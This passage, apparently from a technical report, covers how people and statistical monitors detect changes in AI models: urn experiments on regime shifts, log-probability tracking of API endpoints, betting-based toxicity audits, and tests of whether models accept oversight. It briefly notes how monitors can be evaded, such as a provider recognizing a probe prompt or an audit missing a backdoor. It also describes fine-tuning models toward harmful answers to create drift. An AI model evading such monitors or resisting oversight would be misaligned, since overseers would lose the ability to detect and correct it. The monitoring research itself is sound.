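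Massey and Wu also calculated how strong the evidence was when each person first predicted blue. The correct threshold is a 50% chance that the next ball comes from the blue urn. In the unstable, precise condition, people waited until the chance of a switch was 90% on average. They were probably waiting for only about one extra ball, because one blue ball at the start raises the probability to 69% and a second raises it to 96%.

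In the stable, noisy condition, people first predicted blue when the chance of a switch was only 11%. That figure may exaggerate their belief in a switch. The red urn in this condition is 40% blue, and people predicting random outcomes often guess each one about as often as it occurs, so some may have predicted a blue ball from the red urn. The study does show that neglect is not just a difficulty with stating probabilities, but the 11% threshold is weak evidence about how readily people believe in change.

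### Practice with feedback

In these studies the system changed from one sequence to the next, so people had little chance to get used to any one system. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) therefore assigned each of 240 students to a single condition for 20 sequences. After every sequence, the students saw which urn each ball had come from and how much they had earned.

Participants learned little over the session. Relative to Bayes' rule, 55% of them improved, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected by chance. Earnings relative to Bayes' rule improved reliably in only three conditions, all among the four with the most precise signals. Neglect was strongest in the first four sequences, but in the last four, 40 of 48 comparisons between conditions still went in the predicted direction.

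Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistent the feedback was. People improved more in conditions where what worked on one sequence also worked on the next. To measure this consistency, the researchers first showed that changing the estimate by one fixed amount after each blue ball and by another after each red ball comes close to the correct answers. The best increase after a blue ball is 5 points in the stable, noisy condition and 58 points in the unstable, precise one. They then found the amounts that would have earned the most on one sequence and applied them to the other sequences in the same condition. In one example with precise signals and rare switches, the best amounts for one sequence earned an average of 76 cents on the others. In another, with a diagnosticity of 3 and a switch probability of 10%, they earned an average of 22 cents and lost more than 60 cents on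 some sequences.

This is a bad sign for people who watch AI models. The students got immediate, unambiguous feedback 20 times in about an hour. A user who suspects that a model has changed usually never finds out whether it did, and a company's staff may find out weeks later. Li and colleagues suggest keeping better records and waiting before reacting to a sign of change, but waiting lengthens the detection delay, as a higher threshold does.

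### Is it neglect?

People may treat different systems too similarly for reasons other than inattention. Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), a brain-imaging study also titled *Detecting Regime Shifts*, repeated the urn task with 30 people in a scanner and gave 60 others control tasks. The compression was even stronger than in 2005. Participants treated a switch probability of 1% as if it were 3.7%, and one of 10% as if it were 6.5%. A blue ball should have multiplied the odds of a switch by 1.5 in the noisiest condition and by 9 in the most precise one, but the factors fitted to participants' judgments were about 2 and 3.5. On average, participants overreacted in the absolute sense when signals were noisy and switches were rare.

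Wang and colleagues also found that a person's sensitivity to the switch probability did not predict their sensitivity to noise. The scans fit this result, with activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions varying with people's sensitivity to noise, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, varying with their sensitivity to the switch probability. The behavioral finding matters more to a monitoring team than the scans do, because someone who has learned to allow for noisy replies may still misjudge how often providers change their models.

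eLife published *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) with its peer reviews. One reviewer objected that people are bad at reasoning with numerical probabilities, so the result might reflect how the experimenters presented the information. The reviewer also pointed out that several other mental processes would produce the same data. Some participants may have ignored the numbers, while others may have shifted their answers toward 50% or judged each stated value as closer to the average of the values they had seen in the experiment. For example, someone who had learned that switch probabilities are usually around 5% would treat 1% as higher than it is and 10% as lower.

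Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 experiments had dealt with such concerns by using medians, matched sequences and plain predictions. This answers part of the criticism, because shifting every answer toward 50% cannot explain Study 2, where the correct answers were the same in all conditions, and Study 3 did not ask for probabilities. But neither study rules out that people pull the stated values toward an average. The experiment on learning tests this better, because each student saw only one system and had no other values to average with. The neglect still appeared, though somewhat more weakly than in 2005, so averaging within the experiment may explain part of the effect but cannot explain all of it. Students could still have brought expectations from everyday life about how often things change.

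A more prominent display might help if people overlook the numbers, but if they see the numbers and cannot combine them correctly, it is better to show them the calculated probability. The urn experiments support showing the probability, because the numbers were on the screen the whole time.

People's decisions also don't follow directly from their beliefs. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023), in *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, studied pricing in experimental insurance markets where a shift might be coming. Prices showed the pattern of system neglect when people initially thought a shift unlikely, but not when they initially thought it likely. Seifert and colleagues attribute this to changes in people's willingness to take risks, which strengthened the effect of the misjudgment in the first case and offset it in the second. An engineer deciding whether to roll back an update also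 weighs the consequences of being wrong, so the decision may be better or worse than the engineer's estimate of the probability that the system has changed.

### Evidence that people track change well

People did better in other experiments. In 2014 the psychologist Randy Gallistel and colleagues had people watch a long series of draws and repeatedly estimate the hidden probability behind them, which changed occasionally without warning. Individual estimates were noisy, but the median across people stayed close to the true probability over almost the whole range. Two studies from 2017 had similar results.

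A 1968 experiment by James Chinnis and Cameron Peterson provides weaker support. Massey and Wu cite it as a case of approximately optimal behavior but also list it among the studies that found underreaction. Chinnis and Peterson concluded that people noticed how informative the signals were but were "not adequately sensitive" to it.

The results are compatible because Gallistel's participants estimated the current rate, while Massey and Wu's judged whether a change had occurred. A user may know fairly accurately how often a model refuses requests today and still be wrong about whether this is more than last month, because that comparison also requires remembering last month and having some idea of how much the rate varies by chance. Gallistel's participants also learned about the process by watching it, which may be easier than using two numbers on a screen.

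The estimates in the 2014 study look so good partly because averaging across people cancels individual noise, though not errors that most people share. The estimates in Study 1 were also medians, each taken over 12 people who had judged the same sequence, and they still showed system neglect.

### Reading charts by eye

Staff who monitor a model often look at a chart of past scores and ask whether the level has changed since a release. Behavioral psychologists have long done the same with individual patients, plotting a behavior before and after treatment and judging the effect by eye. Matyas and Greenwood (1990), in *Visual analysis of single-case time series*, showed people such charts, some with a real effect and some without. Depending on the kind of chart, people reported an effect in 16% to 84% of the charts that had none. They missed a real effect in 0% to 22% of cases.

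False alarms increased when the data were noisier and when they had serial dependence, meaning that a random high value tends to be followed by other high values. With serial dependence, a single random jump just after the treatment also raises several later points, so it looks like a lasting change.

The 84% figure is not reliable. *Misjudgment of interrupted time-series graphs due to serial dependence* (Bishara, Peller and Galuska, 2021) lists several problems with the original experiment. Each condition used only one chart, and the chart behind the 84% happened to look so much like a real effect that a common statistical test also indicated one. Four of the five possible answers meant that something had changed, although half the charts showed no effect. The equation that generated the charts also produced a small difference between the two periods when there was serial dependence, even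 without a treatment effect.

Bishara and colleagues corrected these faults and repeated the experiment with 50 members of the public and 46 graduate students, most of them from programs that teach this kind of chart reading. Each person judged 80 charts, each with ten points before the treatment and ten after. Half of the charts contained a real effect. In half of the charts, 30% of each day's random error carried over to the next day. Everyone first practiced on 40 charts with feedback and earned money for correct answers.

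Among charts that had no effect, members of the public reported one in 33% of those without serial dependence and 49% of those with it. The share they marked "definitely an effect" rose from 9% to 20%. A statistical test that allows for serial dependence gave a false alarm on 10% of the same charts, with or without serial dependence. Serial dependence did not significantly change how often people missed real effects.

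The graduate students did about as well as the public. They expected to judge 80% of the charts correctly but got 69% right. After the test, they estimated their accuracy at 65%, so experience with feedback had corrected their overconfidence.

The researchers suggest that people compare the average before the treatment with the average after it and report an effect if the gap looks large. When errors are serially dependent, chance alone produces larger gaps. In simulations with no treatment effect, the average gap was 1.8 points with independent errors and 2.4 points with serially dependent ones. A CUSUM that assumes independence has a similar weakness. An operator can correct its threshold by replaying recorded traffic, but it is hard to correct a person's sense of what looks large in the same way.

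If staff read a new chart every week with a false-alarm rate of 33%, they would raise a false alarm about every third week. The rate might be lower in practice, because half of the charts in the experiment contained a real effect, which gave participants good reason to expect one. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that staff would adjust only partly when change is rarer.

### From urns to language models

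None of these experiments involved an AI model. Participants in the urn tasks were told how often switches happen and how much the two urns differ, but a user doesn't know how often a provider changes a model or how the model will behave afterwards. This probably makes users' judgments worse, though Gallistel's results show that people can learn a good deal by watching.

Detecting a small change in a rate is similar to judging the stable, noisy urns. In the earlier example, an update raises the refusal rate from 5% to 8%. A refusal is then 1.6 times as likely after the update as before it, so it is about as informative as a blue ball from the 60/40 urns. If the chance of an update before any given reply is 1 in 1,000, a user who starts out certain that the model is unchanged should put the probability of a change at 0.16% after one refusal and only 0.8% after three in a row. Many users would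 probably put it far higher. The lowest switch probability in the urn experiments was 1%, and people already treated that as nearly four times larger than it was.

Just after an update, by contrast, a change is likely, and if the failures are plain, such as when code that always ran suddenly stops running, each one is strong evidence. System neglect predicts that people will then be too slow to accept that a change has occurred. Massey and Wu also suggest, without testing it, that people with a stake in the old state react more slowly to signs of change. A company that has just announced an improved model has a stake in believing that it works.

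Replies also contain far more information than colored balls, so a reader can notice a fault that no score measures. But the extra information makes false alarms more likely. If a reader watches 20 independent features of a model's replies, and each has a 5% probability of looking unusual by chance in a given week, at least one will look unusual in 64% of weeks. A reader who decides afterwards which feature matters cannot know the false-alarm rate. It is sensible to treat the observation as a hypothesis and test it on new replies.

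Finally, participants in the experiments worked alone, whereas users talk to one another. Pooling their judgments helps when they bring separate evidence, because many small samples add up to a large one. It helps less when they share a bias, and less still when they influence one another. Someone who has read that a model has become worse may notice failures they would otherwise have attributed to bad luck, and users who see no change have little reason to post. Even a low error rate can produce many complaints. If a million people use a model and 1% of them wrongly conclude each week that it has changed, there are 10,000 false alarms a week. A company therefore can't interpret the number of complaints without knowing how many it normally receives when the model has not changed.

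## Hourly tracking of 189 model endpoints by their token probabilities

An outsider who wants to know how often providers change their models can query the models regularly and test whether the answers still come from the same distribution. This has been expensive: DailyBench, which ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that costs 14 cents a year per model. It sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and examines the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens, ignoring which token was returned.

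### The statistic and the permutation test

Some APIs return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the reply itself. For example, if the probability of one token falls from 61% to 55%, detecting this reliably from replies alone takes about 1,000 replies from before the change and 1,000 from after it. With log probabilities, a few requests from each period may be enough, because the values vary little from one request to the next.

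They do vary, even on an unchanged model. Temperature is not the reason, because the API reports the probabilities from before the random pick. The variation comes from rounding that depends on server load, and from differences between the machines that handle successive requests. Over two weeks in August 2025, GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the prompt "x" fluctuated around steady averages. The method therefore compares averages from two periods:

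$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the first and second period, and $n$ is the number of different tokens returned in either period. If a token is missing from a reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

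Here is an invented example with two tokens and three requests per period.

| | Log probability of "Hello" | Log probability of "It" |
|---|---|---|
| First period | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −1.55, −1.60, −1.65 |
| Second period | −0.57, −0.60, −0.63 | −1.35, −1.40, −1.45 |
| Difference between averages | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The statistic $S$ is the mean of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15. A permutation test checks whether noise could explain a value that large. If the model has not changed, the period a reply came from makes no difference, so shuffling the replies between periods should often produce an $S$ just as large. There are 20 ways to divide six replies into two groups of three. Only the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped give an $S$ of 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%, the lowest possible with three replies per period. With ten per period there are 184,756 divisions,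 and the test tries a random selection of them.

The permutation test works for any noise distribution, but it assumes that the order of the replies carries no information. Server load can violate this assumption because it rises and falls over the day. Comparing whole days removes most of this problem, but it doesn't remove any difference between weekdays and weekends.

### How small a change the method can detect

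To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Some versions had extra training on between 1 and 512 real conversations. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had some of their weights removed, from about a thousandth up to all of them. They mixed their test prompts with other traffic to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server.

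They compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. One asks 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra and compares the scores. The other, Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), checks whether an API serves the model it advertises. It sends about 25 prompts to both the API and a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies to each, and counts the positions at which any two replies to the same prompt match. If replies from the same source match each other more than they match replies from the other source, the two distributions differ, and a permutation test can show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

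| Method | Area under the curve (95% interval) | Cost per year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The curve plots the share of real changes a method detects against its false alarm rate, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison between an original and an altered model gives a higher value of the statistic than a randomly chosen comparison of an original with itself. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The measure is useful for ranking methods, but a monitor has to use one threshold, and it must be very strict because an hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 88 false alarms a year.

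The intervals for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking's clear advantage over the questions is its lower cost. But tracking does better on very small changes. It reliably detected the loss of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions needed a loss of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed a loss of half. Tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In the smallest model, one step of low-rank adaptation changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

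The comparison is somewhat unfair to Model Equality Testing. When some of the same researchers later tried it on nine models at temperature zero with other settings, it reached 0.88 for $67 a year. TinyChange also includes only changes to weights, although customers also encounter new system prompts and serving software.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Because each request costs little, Chauvin and colleagues could send one every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Most of the ten providers were companies that rent out access to open models. The researchers tracked each endpoint for a little under three months on average and collected more than 1.7 million responses in total.

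| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
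| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

The average is a little under one suspected change per endpoint per year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect stability because the published weights stay the same. The results for individual providers are based on few events. OpenAI's lack of suspected changes is still informative, because its endpoints would have had about six at the average rate. DeepSeek also had none, but the study followed only one of its endpoints for about a month, which is too little data to be informative.

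No provider confirmed a specific change. In June and July 2025 the researchers wrote to some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Public records would not have helped much either. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine model developers publish release notes, but that these cover new models and prices far more consistently than changes to existing models.

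Because the researchers had no confirmed changes to work from, they had to set the alarm rule by hand. Every hour, the monitor calculated $S$ between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. It reported a change when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The 1.0 threshold filters out small shifts, and the comparison with the recent average prevents repeated alarms on endpoints that are always noisy.

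The monitor's average run length, meaning how long it would watch an unchanged endpoint on average before raising a false alarm, is unknown. Twelve standard deviations would almost rule out a false alarm if the hourly values were independent and normally distributed. But each value shares nearly all its data with the one before, and nobody knows how often an unchanged endpoint produces extreme values. An outsider can't find out by replaying a period without changes, because only the provider knows when such a period occurred.

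The rule probably misses many changes too. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The example above, with an $S$ of 0.15, is far below that. The field study was thus much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. A six-hour fault fills only a quarter of a 24-hour window, so it shifts the averages by only a quarter as much as a lasting one. The rule may also miss gradual drift, because the monitor compares each day only with the day before. The study's figure of 0.86 changes a year is best read as a rough count of large, sudden and lasting shifts. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as a next step. With a fixed baseline, it could add up small shifts that the current rule ignores.

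### Endpoints that return only text

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. According to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), the main APIs of OpenAI and Google can return up to 20 log probabilities per token. Access can also become harder, as it did in September 2025, when OpenAI began to refuse requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though its own API still accepted them. A provider could also recognize the letter "x" as a test and give it a consistent answer, at the risk of a scandal if anyone noticed. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers have terms of service with clauses that prohibit benchmarking or could be used against it.

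Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, offer a method that needs only the text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the scores from which the model calculates the two tokens' probabilities. If the other tokens are negligible, the model picks the first token at temperature $T$ with probability

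$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

Suppose an update raises $\delta$ from 0 to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to just over 51%, which is very hard to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to more than 99%, which is detectable from a handful of replies. If a prompt has one clear favorite, the model always gives the same reply at low temperature, even after a small update. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the detectability of a small change goes to zero for all other prompts and to infinity for tied prompts, for nearly any direction of change in the weights.

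The method finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. Rounding creates some exact ties, which would otherwise almost never occur, and fluctuations caused by server load help to reveal them. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, the researchers found at least one border input on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. If a provider installed Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic code, the method would probably be harder to use at temperature zero, because the same prompt would always get the same answer.

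On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an area of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, using five prompts with three replies each. The researchers then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. This difference doesn't show that changes have become more frequent, because eight is a small number and the two studies used different endpoints and different hand-set rules.

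One of the eight had a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with about twice as many weights. Together AI had announced the switch in its changelog, but Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that software using the old name would simply have started receiving the new model's answers.

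A third monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), accumulates evidence over time, as CUSUM does. Every few hours it sends an endpoint 800 short requests and compares the replies with a baseline using a permutation test. It combines the results of successive tests and takes a new baseline after each alarm. When the researchers changed a model on their own server, the monitor usually raised an alarm at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

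In December 2025 this monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The change was real, although the model was presumably the same. The month before, the monitor had raised an alarm at nearly every check of one model hosted by DeepInfra, while the same model hosted by its developer, Moonshot, showed no change. An endpoint that differs from its baseline every few hours is probably sending requests to a varying mix of machines. Its users get inconsistent service, but the alarms do not indicate a lasting change in how the model responds.

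### Whether a change matters

Log-probability tracking cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and some of the changes it detects are trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens and back. They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, because even an infrastructure change can alter research results. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a customer who gets an alarm still has to find out whether the change matters.

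The size of a statistical difference is only a limited guide to how much accuracy has changed. In 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. When they compared pairs of endpoints on programming problems, the statistical distance between the replies explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some pairs gave very different replies but had similar accuracy because both mostly failed, in different ways. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined single answers across updates of open models and found that shifts in token probabilities did not reliably predict which programming problems the newer version would get wrong. For some updates, they did no better than chance.

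A harmful change can also leave the first token unaffected. For example, a provider might shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early, and a test of only the first token would miss this. Model Equality Testing covers longer replies, but only to the chosen prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied this test to resellers of commercial models, warns that passing does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model.

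Some auditors deliberately ignore changes they consider legitimate. *KBF* (2026) tests whether resellers have substituted another model, while tolerating new system prompts, settings and serving software. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It assumes that a new setting shifts all the replies a little, while a substitute model adds a few that are very unlike the rest. Such tests check only whether customers are getting the model they paid for, so they could miss a new system prompt that makes the genuine model behave badly.

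Chauvin and colleagues propose using their method as a cheap first check that prompts a more expensive investigation when it detects a change. A company with a product built on the model could then rerun its own tests. A regulator would more likely test for a particular trait, such as toxicity.

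## Auditing a chosen trait: toxicity and willingness to be corrected

A regulator who has certified a model needs a test that detects when the model becomes, say, more toxic, but is not triggered by new hardware. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs only API access. The auditor sends each prompt to the certified model and the current one, and a separate program scores both replies for the chosen trait from 0 to 1. The auditor then decides whether the two sets of scores come from the same distribution.

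An auditor who checks the results after every batch of prompts and stops once the answer seems clear can't rely on an ordinary significance test, because every look at the data is another chance of a false positive. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

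### Betting against "no change"

Richter and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called testing by betting. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and, for each prompt, bets that the model has changed. The bets are fair if the model has not changed, so a large gain is evidence that it has.

In the invented example below, each reply is either toxic or not, and the bettor stakes 40% of their current wealth on each prompt. The bettor wins the stake if only the current model's reply is toxic, loses it if only the certified model's reply is toxic, and otherwise gets it back.

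| Prompt | Certified model | Current model | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not toxic | toxic | 1.4 | $1.40 |
| 2 | not toxic | not toxic | 1 | $1.40 |
| 3 | not toxic | toxic | 1.4 | $1.96 |
| 4 | toxic | not toxic | 0.6 | $1.18 |
| 5 | toxic | toxic | 1 | $1.18 |
| 6 | not toxic | toxic | 1.4 | $1.65 |

Eight more prompts like the last one would bring the wealth to $24.30. If the model has not changed, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at $1 after any number of prompts. The probability of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a bettor who stopped at $20 would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. In general, the auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which keeps the probability of a false positive at or below $\alpha$ no matter how often the auditor checks.

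If the share of toxic replies rises from 5% to 15%, this bettor reaches $20 after about 120 prompts on average. If the share falls instead, the bettor loses money, because the bets were on a rise. Richter and colleagues therefore let a small neural network $\phi$ choose the bets. It assigns each score a number between $-q$ and $q$, where $q$ is less than one half, and each prompt multiplies the wealth by

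$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $b$ is the certified model's score, $b'$ is the current model's score, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which is zero in the strictest version of the test. The limit on $\phi$ keeps the multiplier above zero, so the bettor can't go broke. The network learns only from earlier batches, which keeps the bets on the next batch fair. It can also learn to bet on differences that an average hides, such as more extreme scores at both ends.

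Richter and colleagues tried the strict version on three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers and saved ten altered versions of each. Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored the replies for toxicity. With $\alpha$ at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs and needed fewer prompts for the others. When the researchers compared each original model with itself over up to 4,000 prompts, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

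They also repeated the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts. It gave false positives in 2 of 24 runs (8.3%) on each of two models out of three, and the betting test gave 1 in 24 runs on one model. These counts are small, so Li's 75% is much stronger evidence that repeated testing is a problem in practice.

### How much change to tolerate

The test has a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, because an auditor may not care about very small changes. It measures the size of a change as the largest difference in the average of $\phi$ that any permitted network could produce between the two sets of scores. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the numerator above averages at most $1+\varepsilon$. The bettor then can't expect a gain, because the numerator is divided by $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never smaller than $1+\varepsilon$. This division works like a fee on every bet.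 At a tolerance of 0.0038, the fee is about 0.4% per prompt, so over 1,000 prompts the bettor has to multiply the money 45 times to break even.

Richter and colleagues arrived at 0.0038 by measuring how far toxicity scores moved when they changed only Llama 3's sampling settings, such as raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2. They then fine-tuned the model on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five versions became more toxic, and at low tolerances the test detected each of them in all 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The most toxic version, which was fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

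For translation, the tolerance was the distance produced by adding a few examples to the prompt. Replacing Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, raised the average score on a standard measure of translation quality from 0.168 to 0.297, and the test detected the change in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. With larger models, the test reported no change in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.079, but adding examples to the prompt raised the Llama score to 0.121, which made the tolerance too large for the test to detect the replacement.

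The auditor had declared a change of that size acceptable, so the second result is not an error, but it shows how much the test's outcome depends on the comparison used to set the tolerance. The distance also lacks a fixed scale. Richter and colleagues' estimates for altered models kept growing as the network received more data, up to the full set of prompts. A regulator who wrote a tolerance of 0.0038 into a rule would also have to specify the network and the number of prompts.

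The test can miss a change that affects very few prompts, such as a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular phrase triggers. It also needs replies from the certified model, so if the provider is going to withdraw that model, the auditor has to collect enough replies beforehand.

### From an audit to a monitor

The audit compares two fixed versions, so any change has happened before the first prompt. A monitor may have to wait months for a change, and by then a single bettor has usually lost nearly everything. Fair bets keep the average wealth at $1 only because a few bettors get very lucky. Most bettors win and lose roughly equally often, and a 40% gain followed by a 40% loss turns $1 into 84 cents. After 50 of each, less than a fiftieth of a cent is left, and winnings from a real change would first have to make up that loss.

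Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by having a new bettor start with $1 before every observation. Their e-detector adds up the wealth of all the bettors. If $L_t$ is the multiplier at time $t$, the sum starts at $M_0 = 0$ and follows

$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the bettors' total wealth reaches a threshold. By time $t$ the bettors have brought in $t$ dollars, and if the bets are fair, their expected total is also $t$ dollars. If the threshold is $100,000, the total at the alarm is at least that much, so on average at least 100,000 observations must have passed. The average run length is therefore at least the threshold. A second version tracks only the richest bettor's wealth, and it becomes the CUSUM rule when the multipliers are likelihood ratios.

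A threshold of 20 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% in a single audit, but in a monitor it guarantees an average of only 20 observations between false alarms. If toxicity rises from 5% to 15%, a bettor who starts right after the change needs about 450 prompts to reach a threshold of 100,000, compared with 120 for a threshold of 20. The bettors' combined total reaches 100,000 sooner because later bettors add their winnings.

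E-detectors don't require a model of how the scores behave. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with eight seasons of the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. They assumed only that no game ends with a margin above 80 points, and looked for a change from an average loss of at least one point to an average win of more than one point. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

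Their framework also covers two parallel streams that follow the same distribution until the change, as in the toxicity audit. That distribution may vary over time as long as it varies equally in both streams, so a weekly cycle in the prompts would not cause false alarms if both models received the same prompts. However, as with CUSUM, the guaranteed threshold is usually higher than necessary, which delays detection. An operator can use a lower threshold only with a good model or a long record of normal behavior.

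### Calibrating a fixed set of questions

A betting test can detect that a trait has changed by more than the tolerance, but it does not estimate the size of the change. If it raises no alarm, the auditor doesn't know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan addresses both problems for a fixed set of test questions.

Kaplan's main tests cover two traits. The self-interest test measures whether a model declines resources, access or influence beyond what its task requires. The acceptance of oversight test measures whether a model accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. Each test has 30 questions, each worded six ways, for a total of 180 prompts. An AI classifier labels each reply as aligned or not aligned, and hedged or conditional answers count as not aligned. A third test consists of 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Kaplan ran the tests on Qwen3.5-9B, which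 can reason in writing before it answers, and on Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

The null test compares two rounds of answers from the same version of a model, so any difference is noise. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Kaplan calculated these intervals by resampling whole questions, because answers to six wordings of one question are not independent. In one comparison, treating them as independent would have made the variance look a third as large as it was.

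To check that the tests detect real drift, Kaplan created drift of known strength. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions, and the share with subtly harmful answers, called the dose, ranged from 0% to 100%. The baseline was a model trained only on correct answers, because any fine-tuning can change behavior. Correct medical advice alone made Llama refuse 19 percentage points fewer of the harmful requests, a drop that Kaplan would otherwise have attributed to the harmful advice.

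Kaplan then had the classifier label 600 replies a second time to separate the classifier's noise from the model's. The two labels matched 98.5% of the time, so adding questions improves precision more than making the classifier more consistent would.

A drift must be at least 2.8 standard errors for a test to detect it four times out of five. For Qwen with reasoning on, this threshold was about 3 points on self-interest and 5 to 6 on acceptance of oversight. For Llama, it was about 8 to 11 points on both. Llama gave the aligned answer to only 63% of the self-interest prompts, compared with about 95% for Qwen, and answers vary more when the rate is closer to 50%. On the 35 harmful requests, the threshold was 11 to 23 points. Detecting changes in rare behavior takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each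 version.

When a comparison finds no drift, Kaplan uses a 90% interval to report how large a drift the data still allow. For Qwen with reasoning on and a dose of 75%, the limit was 2.9 points on self-interest, not counting differences of up to about 3 points between servers. With reasoning off and a dose of 25%, the interval ran from a drop of 9.2 points to a rise of 0.3. Reporting both results only as "no significant drift" would hide this difference.

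The intervals are valid only for a single planned comparison. An operator who ran a test every week on an unchanged model would find "significant" drift two or three times a year. Weekly testing therefore requires a stricter threshold or a sequential method such as testing by betting.

### Drift that an average hides

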